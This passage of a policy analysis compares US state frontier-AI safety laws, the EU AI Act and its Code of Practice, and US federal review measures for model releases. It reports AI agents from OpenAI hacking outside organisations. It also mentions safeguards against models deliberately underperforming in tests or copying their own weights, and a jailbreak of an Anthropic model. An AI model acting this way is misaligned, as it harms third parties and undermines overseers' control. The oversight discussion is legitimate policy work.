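Developers will probably work to the shorter deadline everywhere. A developer that discovered an incident on 1 March 2027 would have until 16 March to tell California, but it would have to tell New York and Illinois by about 4 March. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard, because developers offer their models nationwide. That standard would end if Congress overrode the state laws.

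New York has gone furthest in creating a state regulator. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the new office can write regulations and consider further reporting or publication requirements, and large developers pay its running costs. The office must also agree to any schedule other than a quarterly one for sending it summaries of any assessments of the risks from a large developer's internal use of its models, whereas California lets the developer choose any reasonable schedule.

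New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement works more like a company register than a licence. The statement covers the developer's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and neither law lets an official refuse it on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid fees.

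### The Illinois audits

Annual audits are the one major duty that only Illinois imposes. From 1 January 2028, its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large developer to hire an independent third party to audit its compliance. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer can require them to be read on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

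The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it departed from the requirements and why, and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the state.

These audits could reveal that a company had skipped tests it promised to run, which outsiders would struggle to discover. They don't have to assess whether the promised tests were good enough, so a developer could pass by fully following an undemanding framework.

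OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald. It passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. Few firms can provide third-party oversight yet. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise.

### Connecticut's narrower law

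Connecticut protects whistleblowers and requires little else of frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut enacts sweeping AI law* (2026) reports that the law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California and New York. Since 1 October 2026 frontier developers may not retaliate against employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, and by 1 January 2027 the larger ones must have an anonymous internal reporting channel. The state requires no safety plans, model evaluations or transparency reports, according to Kilpatrick's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation*, so an employee who reports a danger could rarely cite a state duty that her employer had broken.

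### Developers write the rules they must follow

The three larger laws make a company's own promises enforceable. Suppose a developer's framework says it will test every new model for help with biological weapons, and hold back any that scores above a certain level until outside assessors approve the safeguards. If a new model scores above that level, the state can hold the developer to that commitment.

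If the developer releases the model without the assessors' approval, it has broken its framework and the Attorney General can sue. If it first raises the level in its framework, the release is consistent with the new version, which it must publish with a justification within 30 days of the change. As the statutes are worded, the developer could release the model during those 30 days, so the public might read the new rule only after the model was available. If the framework had never mentioned outside assessors' approval, releasing the model without it would not have broken the framework.

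No official in any of the three states can reject a framework as too weak, and these laws give nobody the power to block a release. The state can punish a developer for hiding or misdescribing what it does about a risk, but not for openly accepting a large risk. Developers also have a reason to promise less, because a precise commitment to stop at a given test score creates much more legal exposure than a commitment to "consider appropriate mitigations".

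This design had an early test in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing that pausing alone could do more harm than good if less careful competitors carried on.

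SB 53 did not prevent this change. If the policy counted as Anthropic's framework under the law, the company had to publish the new version and its reasons for the change, but it did not have to convince any official that those reasons were good. Continuing to train when the old version required a pause could have brought a penalty of up to $1 million, whereas doing so under the new version would not break a promise to pause.

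Even the duty to give reasons may not have applied, because Anthropic treated the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and had published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet SB 53. A company can apparently put its more ambitious promises in a document that the law doesn't oblige it to follow. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, but openly abandoning a promise isn't misleading.

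Anthropic's argument about competitors also supports a common minimum. A company that fears losing ground by pausing alone would worry less if its rivals had to pause under the same conditions. SB 53 and similar laws can't provide that minimum because they let each developer choose its own conditions.

### The case for this design

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned, called the approach "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent defence of it in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, while late ones may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by producing evidence. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so they design the safety practices and disclose the evidence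 for them, and the government checks their claims.

This argument has some merit, because a legislature that had listed required tests in 2024 would probably have missed some of the ways AI agents now misbehave. California also had little capacity to judge a framework when the law took effect. In February 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta was still building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The state has since gained some expertise, and one contributor to the Carnegie report now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

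The law also improves on voluntary frameworks. The legislature found that the major developers already published them, but that not all reported consistently or in enough detail. A large developer now risks a penalty if it drops its framework or ignores it while claiming to follow it.

Companies get most of the flexibility, though. A developer can change its framework whenever it likes, whereas California needs a new statute to change even the compute threshold. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General update the definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In the final version, the Department of Technology only makes annual recommendations to the legislature. Limited expertise is a good reason not to prescribe methods in detail, but a weaker reason to give nobody the power to reject a plainly inadequate framework, since recognizing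 one would often take less knowledge than writing a good one.

### The criticism, and the bill that California rejected

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". The advocacy group wants stronger federal rules and has an interest in making the state law look weak, but the statute supports its main point. California receives summaries and incident reports that the companies write themselves, and it conducts no routine inspections or audits.

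Singer and colleagues defend the law but accept that it needs to develop. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

California came close to enacting a stricter law than SB 53 in 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047, also written by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to Lawfare, SB 1047 would have required third-party audits and the ability to shut a model down, and would have made developers liable for catastrophic harms. According to the bill's digest on LegiPlex, developers would also have had to send the Attorney General statements of compliance and, on request, the unredacted audit report.

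SB 1047 differed most from its successor in setting its own standard. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, even if the developer's own policy allowed the release. "Unreasonable" is vague, and developers would have had to guess how a court might apply it to a new technology, but they could not have changed the standard by revising their own policies.

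Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of opposing the state bill, and Newsom vetoed it. He argued that it would restrict all applications of frontier AI and didn't match the pace of technological change. He then convened the experts who wrote the California report. The successor bill, SB 53, was milder from the start. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened it further after lobbying by the technology industry.

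Wiener now thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The immediate reason is that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. SB 1047 would have required reports of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting without a user's request, so it might well have covered the hack.

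### Enforcement so far

Neither California nor OpenAI appears to have announced any penalty under SB 53. The Attorney General is nevertheless investigating how OpenAI develops its models. He announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and subpoenaed the company in late September (California Attorney General's office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

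The California Attorney General sued OpenAI in mid-November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. The suit calls OpenAI a public nuisance and its safety claims deceptive, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). It also alleges unfair and unlawful business practices, according to *California v. OpenAI*, published by the compliance website Digital Compliance Bureau. OpenAI disputes the allegations and says it published technical reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

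These are mostly claims under general law, which has no compute threshold and doesn't depend on what a company wrote in its framework. SB 53 could still be relevant, since a claim of unlawful business practices can be based on the violation of another statute. If the general claims succeed, they may constrain the testing of frontier models more than SB 53 does, because a court could find that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate even if they matched its own policy. But such a lawsuit comes after an incident and could take years, and other developers would have to work out from the judgment what the law requires of them.

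From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly figures on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Both sets of figures will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may not learn which company was involved.

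## What does the EU require of the most capable models?

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk, usually the company that developed it, to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission can decide that the provider hasn't done enough, so developers can't change the standard by rewriting their own policies, as they can under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. As Stan notes, the Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

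### How a model qualifies

The Act has a lower tier for general-purpose models and an upper tier for those with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. A systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products built on them. It can concern public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so it is much broader than catastrophic risk in the American state laws.

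Most models enter the upper tier by passing 10^25 FLOP. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission from the day it learns that a model will pass this threshold, which can be well before training ends. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider can argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The argument has to rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A company might succeed if its expensive model scored far below its rivals, but probably not if it only promised good safeguards. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the upper tier.

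The Commission itself can also designate a model, sometimes after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The provider must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons for the request.

### What the Act demands

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model, including its weights, under an open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk.

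For models in the upper tier, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, which reproduces the Act's text, adds four more:

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing such as red-teaming.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use.
- Report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, "without undue delay".
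- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The Act contains little else on the subject. It doesn't specify any tests, or a result that would make a model too dangerous to release. Most of the detail is in a separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

### The risks in the Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign. The part that matters here is the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies only to models with systemic risk. It names four risks that a signatory must always examine:

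- **Weapons.** The model could help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

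The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk includes no equivalent of the last of these. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks and consider specific examples, including concentration of power, sexual images made without consent and risks to public mental health. Consumer rules usually address some of these.

### From a risk to a decision

Under the code, a signatory must complete a full assessment at least once before release and run lighter tests at chosen points along the way, such as when training reaches set amounts of computation. An assessment for cyber offence would go roughly as follows.

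1. The company writes scenarios. In one, a criminal gang might use the model to find unknown flaws in hospital software.
2. It gathers outside evidence, such as records of past attacks, and tests the model. The testers must put in at least as much effort as the attackers in the scenario could, and they must try to prevent the model from deliberately underperforming. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
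3. It compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined in its safety framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities. The company must also leave a safety margin, since its tests may have missed something, the model may improve, and safeguards may fail.
4. If it judges any risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead. It has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The fourth step covers developing and using a model as well as releasing it, so a signatory could have to stop a training run. Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its own promise to pause, has signed this commitment.

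A company still decides how much risk is acceptable, much as it does under SB 53. But it must justify its criteria to the AI Office and keep its framework at least as good as the state of the art. If a company raised a tier's threshold just so that a model would pass, the AI Office could treat this as evidence that the company was no longer mitigating the risk as the Act requires. The company must also estimate in the framework when its models will reach the next tier, which gives the AI Office some warning.

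The security rules are more concrete. At a minimum, signatories must protect against outside attackers comparable to a team of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They must also guard against insiders, including AI models, since a model might try to copy its own weights. They must protect against a foreign intelligence service only if they expect such an attacker, though a leading developer would struggle to justify not expecting one.

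### Outside evaluators

A signatory must have independent evaluators test the model before release, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially, and they need enough time, computing power and access, including access to a version of the model without its usual safeguards where appropriate. Under the code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

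The company can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the company searched early for a qualified tester and found none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception could apply quite often while few organisations can do this work.

After release, the company must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and, where available, to its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. SB 53 only requires a large developer to describe the extent to which it uses outside evaluators.

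### Reports to the AI Office

A signatory must give the AI Office a report on each model. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, how it made the decision, and what would make its reasoning fail. It includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can check whether the raw results support the company's summary of them. The public sees at most a summary of the report. The company must usually update the report every six months for its most capable models.

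Serious incidents have separate deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

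These duties are much wider than California's. A company must report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody has been hurt. The code also covers single deaths and serious harm to mental health. A suicide that a chatbot contributed to could therefore lead to a report about the underlying model, even though a single death falls far below the state laws' threshold.

### Who signed, and what signing changes

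The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that had signed the whole code by September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three leading Chinese developers, are also missing from the list.

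Meta refused to sign the code, but it has the same duties under the Act as OpenAI and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. Signatories can rely on the code, which the Commission has accepted as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) adds that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail.

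However, signing the code doesn't give a company the formal presumption of compliance, which the Act reserves for companies that follow an official European standard. Such a standard would eventually replace the code. Breaking a commitment in the code doesn't automatically break the law either. A signatory that skipped its outside evaluation would mainly lose its easiest proof of compliance, and the Commission would then have to show that it had infringed the Act itself.

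### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

The Commission would normally begin by demanding documents and information. If these aren't enough to establish whether a provider complies, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, under the European Commission's *Article 92*. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the AI Office can demand access to the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and anything the provider's own employees can use. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company can't see what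 the evaluators are testing.

*Article 93* also lets the European Commission ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an official evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model too. A provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding.

Ignoring one of these requests can lead to a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. The same maximum applies to refusing access or giving misleading information. Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. By comparison, the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Before it imposes a fine, the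 Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has started with the mildest of these powers, the request for information. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission's AI Office sent requests to both companies after their agents hacked outside organisations. The office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations were planned, although lawyers dispute whether the Act covers a model that is being tested.

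### Can the Commission stop a release?

The implementing regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It can do so only if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if there is evidence that, at first sight, the provider has infringed the Act.

A company might challenge an order of this kind in court, because Article 93 refers only to requests that a provider restrict a model. The power to order a restriction beforehand appears in a regulation that the Commission wrote to settle procedure. No court seems to have considered this yet.

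This is still very different from requiring approval in advance. The table shows the main dates for an imaginary company that has signed the code. On 1 February 2027, the company learns that one of its models will pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold, its first to do so, and it releases the model on 1 June.

| Date in 2027 | What the company must have done |
|---|---|
| 15 February | Notified the Commission |
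| 15 March | Approved its safety framework, which the AI Office receives within five business days |
| 1 June | Finished its assessment, judged the risks acceptable, and sent the AI Office its report on the model |
| 22 June | Sent the full report, if the AI Office accepted a shorter one at release |

The company never has to wait for an answer from the AI Office. The Office would know about the model for months but, unless it asked earlier, might see the test results only on the day of release. It would then need grounds for an urgent order, whereas an approval system would require the company to justify the release. This difference matters most when officials are busy or unsure, because the model can be released even if the AI Office falls behind, while a drug has to wait for the medicines regulator.

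Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September that the EU could "even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall could work within hours for a hosted model, but an order against a model with published weights would have to come before release to be of much use.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, mainly delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which are AI systems used for sensitive purposes, whatever model they run on. The duties for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027.

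The Omnibus did not change the duties for general-purpose models or the date for enforcing them. The 16 extra months that the maker of a hiring tool has to comply therefore do not apply to the developer of the model inside it. The Omnibus also added the ban on nudification apps and gave some providers more time to label synthetic media.

The Omnibus expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Under the proposal that Christoph described in May, the office would become the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and of AI systems in very large online platforms.

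### Too few staff

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. A year later, 36 people were available for evaluations. The drafters also warned that nobody at the office was assigned to follow frontier developments. They cited Britain's AI Security Institute as a model, because it seeks out candidates itself and pays technical staff far more than government usually does. In a report that Christoph cites, Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

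The Commission can hire outside experts, although Christoph points out that there are even fewer qualified outside evaluators than officials. It also doesn't have to rely on 27 national regulators, whose uneven resources have slowed the enforcement of EU privacy law. The number of companies may be manageable too, since the drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. That would give the AI Office two to seven evaluation staff for each provider, but the assumption depends on the Commission raising the threshold as computation gets cheaper. Staffing still seems the most serious criticism, because the Commission has to evaluate a model itself before it can demand specific safeguards.

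### Companies test their own models

Another objection is that the evidence comes mostly from the companies. They write the scenarios, run most of the tests, choose the outside evaluators and decide whether the result is acceptable. A company under pressure to release a model could make many small choices in its own favour without lying about any of them.

Developers know their models best, and an office of a few dozen people could hardly repeat all their tests. The code tries to make developers' choices visible through the outside evaluations, the random samples and the written justification. These checks should catch careless work and crude dishonesty. They are less likely to catch a company that tests competently but accepts too much risk, unless the AI Office is willing to say so. The Commission has not yet announced that it has rejected any company's judgement of acceptable risk.

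### The burden on companies

Meta's complaint that the code goes beyond the Act has some basis in the text. The Act requires risk assessment in a few lines, while the code sets out dozens of pages of commitments, down to the number of sample outputs. But a company can use another method if it satisfies the Commission. A few weeks of outside testing costs little for a developer that spends hundreds of millions of euros on training a model, although a delay while competitors release their own models could cost more.

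The concern is stronger for smaller companies, because the fixed threshold will gradually catch companies far behind the leaders. Smaller companies can send less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help, and a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Besides a higher threshold, the Commission's *Recital 111* calls for adding benchmarks, and the drafters of the safety chapter wanted a fast, reliable way for companies to contest the presumption. Any of these changes could spare companies whose models pose little systemic risk and leave the AI Office more time for the rest.

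## What does the US federal government ask before a model is released?

A developer doesn't need the US federal government's permission to release a frontier model. The US has no federal law like the EU's, under which the European Commission can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. Even so, in June 2026 federal officials got OpenAI to restrict a launch and made Anthropic withdraw two models. Only the Anthropic case involved a legal order.

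In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report very large training runs to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

Since then federal testing has depended mostly on agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not make the tests public or cover every frontier company. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to share early versions of their models with Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

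The table shows the main steps since then and the legal force of each.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Binds federal agencies; only a request to developers |
| 12 June | Commerce restricts two Anthropic models | Legal order |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to selected partners | Request, probably with some pressure behind it |
| 3 August | The White House confirms a final testing framework | Voluntary |
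| 29 September | Six companies sign the Joint Commitment | Promise |
| 3 December | The six companies accept deadlines | Promise |

### Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's official text in the Federal Register, concerns "covered frontier models", which it defines by their cyber capabilities rather than by training computation. Agencies must develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are above the threshold, after consulting other officials.

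A capability test can catch a small, efficient model that a compute threshold would miss. But this test measures only cyber capability, so it would not cover a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety, such as whether a model acts on human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

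Suppose a company plans to give a new model to its first outside partners on 1 March 2027. If the company takes part, the process would go roughly as follows.

1. While still developing the model, the company asks the government whether it counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days before the partners get it, so from 30 January at the earliest. The government must protect the company's secrets.
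3. The company and the government together choose the "trusted partners". These might include a bank or an electricity company that wants to find the flaws in its own systems before attackers can use a similar model.
4. The company releases the model to the public when it chooses.

Three departments lead this work: the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They have to consult NIST and several White House officials.

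If the testers discovered on 10 February that the model could break into hospital networks, they could warn the company and ask it to wait, but the order gives them no power to make it wait. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The order also creates no right that a company or a member of the public could enforce in court.

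The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money. If agencies collect sensitive details about many companies' models, their systems become a more attractive target for hackers.

The licensing clause only prevents agencies from using this order as the basis for a licence. Another clause preserves their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

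### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June Anthropic received a government directive to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban included people living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department.

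In the weeks before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations to test the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. The company still received an order after the launch.

The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The company argued that other public models could find the same flaws, and that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. Anthropic was defending its own product, and outsiders had no official account to compare with its version.

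Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters dealt with particular customers, but this one covered every foreign national in the world. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce was using laws on the transfer of sensitive technology to regulate the mere use of a model.

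The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls, then restored Fable 5 worldwide. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Other developers could not tell from this how to avoid a similar order.

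Export control is also a poor tool for AI safety. If Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality, it could have kept serving Americans, including American criminals. The order cut off everyone only because Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were American.

The secrecy encouraged some observers to speculate that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

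### The request to OpenAI

On 24 June, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the company would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to, according to The Information. OpenAI had been previewing the model with officials for about a month. Nobody has reported a legal order requiring the restrictions.

Accounts differ on who chose the partners. The Decoder quotes a memo in which Altman wrote that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also reported that the government had to approve each customer, and that there were around 20 partners at launch. In its public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. If the memo is right, officials decided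 for almost two weeks which businesses could use OpenAI's strongest model.

OpenAI described its case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). But it said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

During the preview, CAISI ran more tests and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios on 7 July that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch, and the launch followed two days later. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) also quotes a White House official who denied this. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited Executive Order 14409 and said any testing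 was voluntary.

The denial seems legally correct, since OpenAI could apparently have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking any federal rule. But two weeks earlier the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, had used a letter that gave no details to force OpenAI's main rival to shut down two models. This probably influenced OpenAI's decision.

These two cases partly support the claim by Americans for Responsible Innovation that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria. The criteria were unspecified, but the cases are weaker evidence that the administration regularly prevents releases, because there are only two, one involved models that were already in use, and the other release went ahead on a smaller scale.

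### A framework that outsiders can't read

OpenAI said in June that it was helping the administration develop a repeatable process. The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to design one. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework.

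CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. There appear to have been no reports by early December that it had been published.

Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large developers had read the rules, while the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the rules published. Developers that publish their weights arguably need advance notice the most, because they can't recall a model if officials object after its release.

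The government has a good reason to keep the framework's cyber tests secret. If it published them, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers could learn which techniques worry the NSA. This doesn't explain why the procedure has to be secret too. The government could publish the terms on which it gets access, what it does with the results, and how it picks trusted partners without revealing the test questions.

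The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It notes that no established criteria exist for trusted partners. A regional hospital chain that wants early access therefore can't tell whether it qualifies, and a rejected company can't show that officials treated it unfairly.

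It proposes a fairly modest remedy, in which federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would act as third-party assessors and government agencies would keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. Adding an assessor would take time from a window of only 30 days, but it would make the critics' main complaints much weaker.

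### The Joint Commitment

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and several developers called for slower progress, Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House. On 29 September, six of the companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (listed under SpaceX in later announcements). Microsoft, which had agreed to federal testing in May, did not sign. The document is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Duggan, 2026).

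The commitment has four parts, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes:

- **Controls.** The company adopts internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.
- **Internal monitoring.** Oversight staff have enough authority to prevent models from hacking or gaining improper access to technical systems.
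- **Independent audits.** Outside auditors assess the company.
- **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board reviews internal reports on the controls.

The first two parts of the Joint Commitment could affect a model long before release, because a company can monitor an agent during testing. Executive Order 14409 mostly covers the last weeks before outsiders get access, so the Joint Commitment is better suited to incidents like the Hugging Face hack.

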